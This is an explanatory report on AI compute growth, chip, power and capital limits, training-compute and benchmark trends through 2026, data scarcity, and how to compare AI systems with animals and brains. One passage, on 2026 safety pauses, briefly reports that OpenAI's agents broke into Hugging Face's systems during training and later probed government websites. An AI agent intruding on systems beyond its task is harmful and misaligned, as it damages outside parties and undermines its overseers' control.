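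About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders asked for 5.75% interest on most of this protected part and 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion, which also ranks behind the rest for repayment. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, for which Google has made similar promises.

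Investors still invest in steps, though much shorter ones than the lead-time argument assumes. The lenders release the money for the chips in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. This protects them from paying for chips that never come, but they don't learn from it whether Anthropic will earn enough to keep paying for five years.

### Memory chips

An AI chip needs three main components. Logic dies do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory supply the data, and advanced packaging joins the two. Packaging was the main bottleneck until early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%.

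Epoch AI calculated that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Factories that make logic for phones and laptops could therefore switch to AI chips, whereas more memory and packaging mostly require new production lines. If AI's use of advanced logic grew 2.5-fold a year, it would equal all of today's production in about 2.3 years, though better chip designs would lengthen that period.

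One company in Taiwan makes nearly all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so an accident or a conflict there could slow compute growth more than any of the trends above. For now, output is still rising. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more computing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

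### Electricity and grid connections

The largest site's computing power has doubled every seven months, while its power capacity has doubled every ten. Power capacity has grown more slowly because chips have become more efficient, delivering roughly 1.4 times as much computing power per watt each year. A developer that wants to quadruple its computing power in a year must therefore nearly triple its electricity supply.

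OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025. Outside forecasts put it at 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026, another tripling, but OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" GW range. If that means 12 GW, OpenAI's own plans already include a modest slowdown, with power capacity growing about 2.2-fold in 2027 and computing power about threefold.

Getting power to a particular place is the hard part. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. A site that already has a grid connection, permits and electrical equipment is therefore much more useful to a developer than empty land, which is why Anthropic's five new data centres involve several construction companies in different power markets. Building at several sites at once avoids depending on the queue at any one of them, but a training run that uses all the chips must then exchange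 updates over long distances.

### Capital

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together spent $156.1 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before. Epoch AI projects over $1 trillion for 2027. American investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share.

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for this from what their businesses earned. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on their savings. They could do so for some time, but their spending would then depend on how much profit lenders and shareholders expect it to produce.

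Some people in the industry already consider money the tighter limit. At a panel held by The Information, executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda discussed a growing gap between the demand for data centres and the funds to build them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of one gigawatt of data-centre capacity at up to $50 billion, and the consultancy McKinsey projects demand of 156 GW by 2030, which together imply an investment of around $7 trillion. The three cloud companies are much smaller than the hyperscalers and must raise most of their money from outside, so they would notice a shortage of capital first. Anthropic's loans show that a leading developer backed by a large supplier is in a better position.

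Evidence from 2026 suggests that physical supply is the nearer limit. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though hyperscalers were on course to spend nearly $700 billion that year. This could change quickly if revenue fell short of expectations.

### What a training run in 2030 would take

The table below projects training compute from Grok 4 in July 2025 to July 2030 along three paths. On the first, compute keeps growing fivefold a year. On the second, growth slows to 3.6-fold a year after July 2027 because training runs stop getting longer, and on the third it slows to 2.5-fold, the growth rate of chip sales.

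| Growth after July 2027 | Training compute in July 2030 | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost of the data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.6×10^30 FLOP | 230 million | 80 GW | $3.2 trillion |
| 3.6-fold | 5.7×10^29 FLOP | 85 million | 29 GW | $1.2 trillion |
| 2.5-fold | 2×10^29 FLOP | 29 million | 10 GW | $400 billion |

These rough calculations assume a training run of 8.6 months at 30% of peak speed. The cost and power estimates start from Amazon's New Carlisle site, which had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, cost $35 billion and needed 1.1 GW of power. They also assume that chips keep improving at recent rates.

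The third path looks feasible. It needs about five times as much power as OpenAI had for all its work at the end of 2025, but less than OpenAI plans to have by the end of 2027. The first path needs more than forty times OpenAI's 2025 power for a single run. At 20 tokens per parameter, every path also needs more text than the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens.

### Progress with slower compute growth

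The total amount of compute can keep growing during a slowdown. Suppose the world's total has been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then stays flat. Companies still add new chips to those they already have, and each year's purchase is 1.35 times as powerful as the last. If few old chips are retired, the total then grows by about 80% in the first year, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly when the leading developers run out of room to expand.

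Better algorithms would also keep helping. If they triple the value of each FLOP every year and training compute grows fivefold, effective compute (the product of the two gains) grows 15-fold. If compute growth falls to 2.5-fold, effective compute still grows 7.5-fold. That is 26% slower on a logarithmic scale, which suits a loss that falls by a similar proportion each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. An improvement that took four years on the old trend would take about five and a half.

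This assumes that researchers keep finding better algorithms at the same pace. Progress may slow, because researchers test new ideas by training models, and Epoch AI expects fewer or smaller experiments to make discoveries harder. If algorithmic progress slowed by the same proportion as compute growth, the four-year improvement would take seven years.

How much algorithmic progress depends on compute is therefore as important as the date of the slowdown. If progress depends mainly on a few large experiments, developers could protect them by cutting other research, and progress would slow little at first. If researchers need many attempts at a scale close to the final model, progress could slow even before the largest training runs stop growing, because those runs would take chips away from the experiments.

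## What the largest models of 2023 to 2026 show

If a shortage of text or chips were already holding AI back, training runs should have stopped growing or abilities should have levelled off. Several leading developers did release models in 2024 and 2025 that used little more training compute than GPT-4, and GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor, but abilities improved faster than before.

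### Training compute from GPT-4 to Grok 4

OpenAI has never published the training compute of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so its peak is some 3.3×10^14 FLOP/s. At 30% of peak speed, 95 days of training come to

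25,000 × 3.3×10^14 × 0.3 × 8.2 million seconds ≈ 2×10^25 FLOP

Villalobos and colleagues assumed 5×10^25 in their forecast of data use, so the estimates differ by a factor of 2.5 even for the best-studied closed model.

GPT-4.5 followed in February 2025. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI expects that it used only slightly less training compute than Grok 4, which would bring it closer to 5×10^26 FLOP. The notes titled *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough computing power for the run, so the company had to train across several.

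Grok 4 used an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP, 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, and came out 28 months later. Compute therefore grew about fourfold a year between the two models, somewhat below the fivefold trend. But GPT-4 is an unusually high starting point. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led Epoch AI's ranking of models for about a year, while the leaders since then have stayed on top for a median of seven weeks.

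Very large training runs were also rare. Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly beat them.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had historically increased training compute about 100-fold from one whole-numbered GPT model to the next. GPT-5 would have needed at least 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it used less even than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

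The main reason was that developers had found a cheaper way to improve models. They had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, which covers everything after it. Around September 2024 they learned to use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to match a model that had needed $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

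This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and people must first design the training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at programming. A smaller model would also be cheaper to run, although OpenAI could have made one by distilling a larger model.

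A temporary shortage of chips also limited training. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them. The run would probably have needed more than that minimum, tying up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months when the company also needed them for users and experiments.

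GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even if its final training run took less. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Reinforcement learning also could not keep saving compute at the same rate. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute used for it tenfold every four months. If it starts at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it matches pretraining after eight months, and tripling it from there doubles the compute for the whole run. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted that the next flagship, GPT-6, would use more compute than GPT-4.5.

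### Larger models in 2026

Both leading American developers returned to larger models in 2026. In April, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reported that OpenAI was about to release a "massive new base model", code-named Spud, which became GPT-5.5. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "a new pre-train", meaning that the company had repeated the first stage of training instead of only refining an older model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that it belongs to the Mythos class, which seems to be simply the company's largest, though Anthropic has not disclosed technical details.

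There seems to be no public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model of 2026. In late September of that year, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, though the model was more than a year old.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Brockman described it as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, and Nvidia's chief executive said they were of its Grace Blackwell generation. Each of these chips can do about 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a training time of 90 to 120 days, without a source. At 30% of peak speed, training would have taken roughly 6×10^26 to 8×10^26 FLOP.

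That would be more than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI predicted, but only slightly more than Grok 4. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have reached about 3×10^27 by September 2026. The calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because the number of chips is a minimum, the duration is unconfirmed, and some of the work may have used faster, less precise arithmetic.

If it is roughly right, OpenAI had room for a larger run. One hundred thousand of these chips are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or a seventh of the company's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI may have held back because it lacked enough good text to justify a larger run, or because experiments and paying customers were a better use of the chips. The size of the run alone is not enough to tell which. Nvidia expects the next run to use 400,000 GPUs, which would mean around 3×10^27 FLOP at the same speed and duration.

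The pauses of 2026 were safety decisions, so they are no evidence of a shortage of text or chips. In June, the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6 because of the risk of cyberattacks. Hashim notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the same concern had already blocked Fable. In August, OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The Associated Press reported a broader pause in September, after agents had probed government websites. Holding back a model does make progress look slower when models are arranged by release date.

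### The record of ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on several benchmarks, so that models tested on different ones can be compared. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary because Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

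The table combines scores from Epoch AI with the compute estimates. The last two scores come from November 2026, after Epoch AI changed its statistical method. This change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. The compute figures for DeepSeek's models cover only pretraining.

| Model | Release | Index score | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 2×10^25 |
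| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133 | 3×10^24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | under 6×10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 | 2×10^26 to 5×10^26 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | under 6×10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 | 5×10^26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | probably less than GPT-4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149 | 9×10^24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | no public estimate |
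| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | no public estimate |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | no public estimate |

Training compute predicts ability poorly across these models. GPT-4.5 scored four points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same week, despite using at least three times as much compute. Grok 4 only matched o3's score.

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress accelerated by 90%, starting in April 2024. Reasoning models may not fully explain the acceleration, because it began five months before they appeared. Claude Fable 5.2 is above even the faster trend, but Epoch AI cautions that this is a single data point.

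Scores on individual benchmarks have changed more sharply. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%. Epoch AI corrected many errors in the problems between the two results, but the corrections cannot account for most of the gain.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. When it was released in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5%. Six months later, OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra, using software OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a game. With the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, Astra scored 62.7%.

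Both benchmarks have answers or outcomes that a program can check, which suits reinforcement learning. Progress is less even elsewhere. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software engineering version, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

### Where the gains came from

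GPT-4.5 disappointed many users, but its results don't show that larger pretraining runs had stopped improving models. *Pre-training isn't dead* estimated how much benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, using eight Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them all within eight months, so its methods probably changed little between them. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this estimate predicts for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute.

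This test overstates the benefit of additional pretraining compute, because it includes gains from two years of better methods. The Capabilities Index allows a rough correction. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 50 times as much compute as its 8-billion-parameter version and scored 129 compared with 115, a gain of about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, if better algorithms also made compute three times as effective each year, GPT-4.5 should have scored about 16 points above GPT-4, but it scored only 11 points above. The shortfall could be a sign of diminishing returns, or it could be noise, since each score is uncertain by several points.

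Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, but estimates of the reduction vary widely. Epoch AI estimates a two- to sixfold reduction a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis on LessWrong, estimates catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match earlier models' abilities, at an average of around 44- to 60-fold a year, but closer to 20-fold for some levels of ability.

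The table helps explain the disagreement. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, scored higher with a sixth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released nine months after Grok 4, scored slightly higher with about a fiftieth of the compute, which implies a factor of well over 100 a year. The second comparison exaggerates general progress, because xAI spent heavily for a modest result. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that the company "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". A developer that is catching up can also copy published methods and train on text from stronger models, while a developer at the frontier has to work out new methods itself.

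The effect of reinforcement learning is easier to isolate in DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek made it by further training the base model of V3, without a new pretraining run. R1 scored 140 in January 2025, 7 points more than V3 had scored a month earlier, and the 90% intervals of the two scores do not overlap.

Reasoning helps partly because a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering does far more computation per question. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computation on each answer. In Epoch AI's scores, the Pro versions scored less than half a point higher than the standard versions for o3 and GPT-5, 2 points higher for GPT-5.4 and 3 points higher for GPT-5.5. Longer answers have also become more affordable. According to Epoch AI, the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

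Larger models still seem to have advantages. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 beat the previous leader by 7 points on a test of factual knowledge, and open models with large gaps between their scores on this test usually differ in size. On the Capabilities Index, Fable 5 scored 5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released less than two weeks earlier. But Claude Opus 5, from the class below, came within a point of Fable 5 by late July.

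Nobody outside the companies can divide the gains among these causes, because developers changed the models' size, data, algorithms and reinforcement learning between releases. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, and those estimates cannot then be used to test whether compute improves the scores. There is also no agreed definition of training compute. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, the compute used to train the large model could reasonably count towards both.

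### "Peak data"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that the world had reached "peak data". He argued that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because there is only one internet, so pretraining in its existing form would end. In January 2025, Elon Musk claimed that AI developers had already exhausted all human data for training.

Sutskever's point about the supply of training data has held up fairly well. Google's index of the web has hardly grown in a decade, and the largest published training sets were no bigger in 2026 than in 2025. He was also right that developers would look for other ways to improve their models. But pretraining has not ended. OpenAI and Anthropic both went back to larger base models in 2026, and the best index score rose from 143 in the month of his talk to 174 less than two years later.

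Musk's claim is false if taken literally. The 40 trillion tokens used to train Llama 4 Scout are at most two thirds of the distinct web text that Villalobos and colleagues consider good enough for training. Their total excludes private messages and most closed platforms.

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* rejects both statements and estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of all data, with more than 180 zettabytes remaining. That total includes every kind of digital file, so the percentage is a poor measure of how much useful writing is left. Llama 4 Scout's training text would take up roughly 160 terabytes, less than a billionth of the total. OpenMined builds networks for sharing private data, so it has an interest in the argument. Its better point is that hospitals, companies and laboratories hold specialised records that web crawlers cannot reach.

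Musk's claim could still be true in a narrower sense, if by early 2025 the leading developers had used nearly all the public text they considered worth training on. They have not published what they collected or rejected, so outsiders cannot check.

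## What a fair comparison between an AI system and an animal requires

Since 2023, AI models have improved quickly on benchmarks that mostly consist of problems a person can write down and a program can mark. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, prefers to judge AI by what a cat or a dog can do, and he thinks it falls far short of that standard.

### Cats, dogs and dishwashers

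In a February 2023 post, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, LeCun wrote that a cat has "way more common sense" than any language model and understands the world far better. He added that developers would have to reach cat-level and dog-level AI before human-level AI. He has repeated the claim since, sometimes naming a different animal. A slide from his Brown University lecture *World Models* (2026) has the heading "AI sucks! (compared to animals)". According to DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”*, he told the BBC that summer that no robot understands the physical world even as well as a rat.

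LeCun's considered position is narrower, since he grants that language models are very good at programming and mathematics. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that current systems don't come close to animals "at least in their understanding of the physical world and ability to plan". He also has a commercial interest in this view, because his company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to build an alternative to language models.

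Many of his examples show a gap between machines and people well, but they aren't about animals. Under the heading about animals, he asks why AI cannot clear the dinner table, clean the house or learn to drive in 20 hours, but no cat can do these things either. TheWrap reports that he once illustrated the lack of "even dog intelligence" with a system that can pass the bar exam but cannot learn to load a dishwasher. He does say that any cat can plan highly complex actions, but he doesn't say which actions.

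His definition of intelligence, the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training, is more useful because researchers can measure it. A researcher could put food on a shelf that a cat can reach only by way of a chair and a table, then count how many cats get there on the first attempt and how many attempts the others need. The researcher could then test a robot with a similar reach in the same room and record its earlier training. This would test planning in a new place. Predicting how objects fall and crossing rough ground would need separate tests, and a system might do well on one and badly on another.

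The main objection to phrases like "cat-level AI" is that they put all abilities on one scale, with cats somewhere below people. LeCun himself gives the counterargument when he says that human intelligence is specialised for what helped our species survive, and that a $30 gadget can beat a person at chess. A system can therefore solve research-level mathematics, as GPT-6 Astra does, and still be worse than a mouse at crossing a cluttered room. LeCun's order of development, with cats before people, makes sense only for the abilities that cats and people share.

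### Rules from the study of animals

Researchers in comparative cognition, the study of animal minds, have dealt with such problems for over a century. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, argue that AI researchers should adopt the field's methods. They start from what they call the cognition thesis, that very different kinds of system can have cognition if their parts are suitably arranged. Comparative researchers have already extended their search for cognition from apes and birds to bees, octopuses and slime moulds. With any unfamiliar subject, they risk failing to recognise an ability it has (under-attribution) or crediting it with one it lacks (over-attribution).

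Under-attribution happens when researchers treat failure on a test as proof that the ability is missing. In one test of whether dogs can keep track of a hidden object, an experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs did not reliably search behind the screen, so researchers at first concluded that they lacked the ability. Later research found that the container distracted the dogs and they followed it instead. Several other measures now suggest that dogs do keep track of hidden objects. SciTechDaily reports that honeybees likewise failed to tell four shapes from five until researchers changed the training procedure.

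Success can be just as misleading, so researchers prefer the simplest explanation that fits. *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which bees seemed to have learned to choose shapes by relative size. The sequence of choices showed that partway through training the bees had switched to an easier strategy of repeating a choice that had just brought sugar and changing after one that had not.

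Sometimes an animal gets the answer from the experimenter. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* describes a horse called Clever Hans, who appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping his hoof until he saw the questioner unintentionally signal that he had reached the right number. Researchers now guard against this by not telling people involved in a test the right answer. The people who scored MaBouDi and colleagues' test videos, for example, did not know which rule each bee had learned.

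A test also has to suit the subject's senses and body. Even a clever bee will fail a test that depends on a shape too small for it to see. Researchers can measure this limit directly. In the study *Effects of object motion on visual acuity in honeybees*, they trained bees to visit a diamond-shaped flower, then offered them a choice between a diamond and a disc at sizes from 3.1 down to 0.44 degrees of the visual field.

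Researchers test with new examples to distinguish learning a rule from memorising the training examples. *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* (Giurfa, 2025) describes the standard design, in which a bee earns sugar during training and then chooses without any reward, often between patterns it has never seen. New patterns help only if the bee can't choose correctly by relying on something other than the rule.

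Matching prior experience is the hardest rule to follow. On 30 November, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported LeCun's latest argument that text alone will never produce human-level AI, because a four-year-old has already taken in as much data by eye as the largest language models get from text. His slides show that two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying one byte a second for 16,000 waking hours, deliver about 1.1×10^14 bytes, while 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each make 0.9×10^14.

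The totals are close, but bytes are a poor measure of experience because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, which makes much of the visual data repetitive. V-JEPA 2, a video model that LeCun presents in the same slides, learned from a million hours of video, more than 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake. Measured in hours, the model has had far more experience than the child, although the child could also handle objects.

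### Do honeybees use number?

Karl von Frisch, who discovered that bees dance to tell each other where food is, wrote in 1962 that a bee's brain was not made for thinking. Many researchers now disagree, and their evidence includes experiments with numbers. In 2018, Scarlett Howard and colleagues reported that honeybees could learn to choose the card with more shapes or the card with fewer, and that the bees ranked a blank card below all the others, as though it stood for zero.

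Such cards are difficult to design, because a card with more shapes usually also has more black on it. Howard and colleagues kept the total black area constant, but this unavoidably introduces another cue, the total length of the shapes' edges. If four equal squares have the same total area as one large square, each has half its side length, so together they have twice as much edge. For n equal squares, the total edge is √n times that of a single square with the same total area. MaBouDi and colleagues found that edge length on the 2018 cards correlated strongly with the number of shapes (0.93), as did spatial frequency (0.92), which is roughly how often the picture changes between dark and light.

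MaBouDi and colleagues trained 20 honeybees with these cards. Ten found sugar water on cards with more shapes and an unpleasant quinine solution on cards with fewer, and the other ten had the opposite rule. After an average of 41 choices, the bees were getting at least 8 out of 10 right. They then chose among new cards without any reward:

| Test cards | Choices that followed number | Choices that followed the other visual cues |
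|---|---|---|
| Number and the other cues agree | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Same number, different cues | does not apply | 67.5% |
| Number and the other cues conflict | 36.7% | 63.3% |

A bee choosing by number would have had no preference in the second test. In the third test, such a bee, if trained to choose more shapes, would have picked three shapes over two, but the bees mostly chose the two shapes, which had a greater total edge length.

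The team also built a model of nine simulated neurons. Seven responded to different spatial frequencies and sent signals to an eighth, which made the decision. The ninth signalled reward or punishment, and each signal adjusted the connections to increase the difference between the decision neuron's responses to right and wrong cards. Nothing in the model represented number. The model still applied "more" or "fewer" to new shapes and to numbers outside its training range, and it ranked a blank card lowest because the card had no changes between dark and light.

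So bees could have produced the 2018 results without any sense of number. Bees may not work like the model, though, and MaBouDi told The Engineer that the findings don't rule out that bees understand numbers.

Howard and Mirko Zanon of the University of Trento replied with colleagues in 2026, analysing the cards from earlier experiments as a bee would see them. MaBouDi and colleagues had calculated spatial frequency by adding up all the detail in the image, including detail too fine for a bee's eye to resolve. According to Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test*, the criticism based on spatial frequency no longer held once the analysis allowed for the bee's eyesight. Zanon told Giusti (2026), in *The Math Skills of Honey Bess*, that the bees' choices fitted the number of shapes better than their size, arrangement or the space they took up.

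Popular Science's *Honeybees understand basic math* quotes a sentence from the paper that refers to "abstract numerical reasoning". Zanon himself describes the ability more modestly, as a quick estimate of how many things are in view, which requires no counting and which many animals seem to have.

The disagreement is about what the bees saw, not their scores, and the reply makes spatial frequency a much weaker explanation. But Howard was defending her own experiments, and analysing old cards cannot replace new trials in which number is tested against every other cue at a resolution bees can see. MaBouDi and colleagues recommend varying all the cues within a single test, because an animal that has learned several can fall back on whichever is left. They also recommend tests that combine senses. Monkeys have matched a mixed series of shapes and tones to the same number of squares, which edge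 length cannot explain. For now, honeybees most likely have some sense of number and also use easier cues when they can.

### Applying the rules to machines

A language model may have seen a test and its answer in its training data. LeCun likes to stand a pen on its tip and ask what will happen when he lets go. A small child knows that it will fall but that nobody can say which way, whereas LeCun expects a language model to pick one direction. News sites have now printed the right answer, so a model trained on those pages could repeat it without being able to predict how anything else falls. Replacing the pen with a broom would not fix this because the same answer would still be right, just as the bees could still rely on edge length if a new shape had the same edge length. A better test would use an arrangement of objects whose behaviour the researchers had to discover by trying it.

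Putting a physical task into words also changes it. The sentence "The treat is in the box, and the box is now behind the screen" gives a model the objects and their locations. A dog has to work these out from what it sees and then walk to the right place. A correct answer from the model is evidence that it can reason about a described event, but not that it could follow the treat in a video.

Text can also make a model look worse than it is. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of 100100100 + 999999. A language model receives common groups of digits as single tokens, so it doesn't see the separate digits as a person does. When researchers reduce this problem, its arithmetic improves greatly. Image-recognition models, like Clever Hans, can look better than they are. They can match or beat people at naming objects, yet changes too small for a person to notice can ruin their accuracy, because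 they rely mostly on textures and other surface patterns.

Motivation is another difference. MaBouDi and colleagues gave their bees extra rewarded trials between tests to keep them interested. An animal may fail a test because it isn't hungry. This can't happen to an AI agent trained by reinforcement learning, which earns points from a reward function, a rule in its program, and never gets full or leaves the test. Points can also provide more information than food does. If an agent earns one for every step towards the goal, it learns at each step whether it is going the right way, while an animal may find out only when it arrives. The designers of Animal-AI, a simulated arena for giving animal tests to AI agents, also have to decide how to reward the agents.

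### Whether evolution counts as training

LeCun's calculation for the four-year-old counts only the data received after birth. But natural selection has shaped a newborn animal's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while an untrained network starts with random weights. If selection counts as training, small animals are less efficient learners than they appear, and pretraining on trillions of tokens is closer to evolution than to learning within a lifetime.

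An animal inherits very little information. The honeybee genome has roughly 250 million letters, or about 60 megabytes at two bits per letter. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model begins every new task with 1.6 trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, they hold about 25,000 times as much data as the bee's genome. A bee inherits instructions for growing a brain that learns some things easily, but no record of its ancestors' flights. The nearest equivalent in AI may be the design of the network and its learning method, which developers also keep or discard according to results. But a small genome can be the product of an enormous search, so its size doesn't measure how much evolution contributed.

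How to count evolution depends on the question. A study of how efficiently brains and networks learn from experience should compare a newborn animal with an untrained network and accept that the animal has a head start. A study of what today's systems can do should treat both evolution and pretraining as preparation, then count how many trials each subject needs to learn a new task. MaBouDi and colleagues' bees needed about 41 trials. The same choice arises when comparing bees with image-recognition models on matching pictures. Language models are harder still to compare with animals, because people with evolved brains wrote the models' training text.

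### Five questions to ask

Anyone who reads that a machine has matched an animal, or fallen short of one, can ask:

1. Which species and which task does the claim concern, and did the animal and the machine both do that task under comparable conditions?
2. Did the test suit the senses and body of each, and did each have a comparable incentive to succeed?
3. Could a simpler strategy or an unintended cue produce the same score, and did the researchers check?
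4. Was the test new to both in the respect that matters, or could either have learned the answer beforehand?
5. How much experience did each have before the test, and how does the comparison treat pretraining and evolution?

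## Comparing models with animal brains by amount of computation

Some researchers compare machines with animals by the amount of computation they use. They estimate an animal's brain compute, the FLOP/s that would be enough to reproduce what its brain does, and then look for machines that use a similar amount. This avoids having to design a test that is fair to both, but it depends on quantities that neuroscientists know only roughly.

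### From neurons and synapses to FLOP/s

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses. When the combined signal is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse on to the next neurons. A program that imitates this has to calculate the effect of every pulse at every synapse it reaches, and it has to decide when each neuron should fire. Adding the two costs gives

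brain compute = S × r × c + N × d

where S is the number of synapses, r is the number of pulses that reach each synapse per second, c is the FLOP needed per pulse, N is the number of neurons, and d is the FLOP/s needed to decide when one neuron fires.

Anatomists can estimate S and N by counting. The values of c and d depend on how much biological detail matters for behaviour, which nobody knows. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts on the question for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The table applies his ranges to a human brain with 10^14 synapses and 10^11 neurons:

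| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Pulses per synapse per second (r) | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per pulse (c) | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s per neuron (d) | 100 | 1 million |
| All synapses (S × r × c) | 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^16 FLOP/s |
| All neurons (N × d) | 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |

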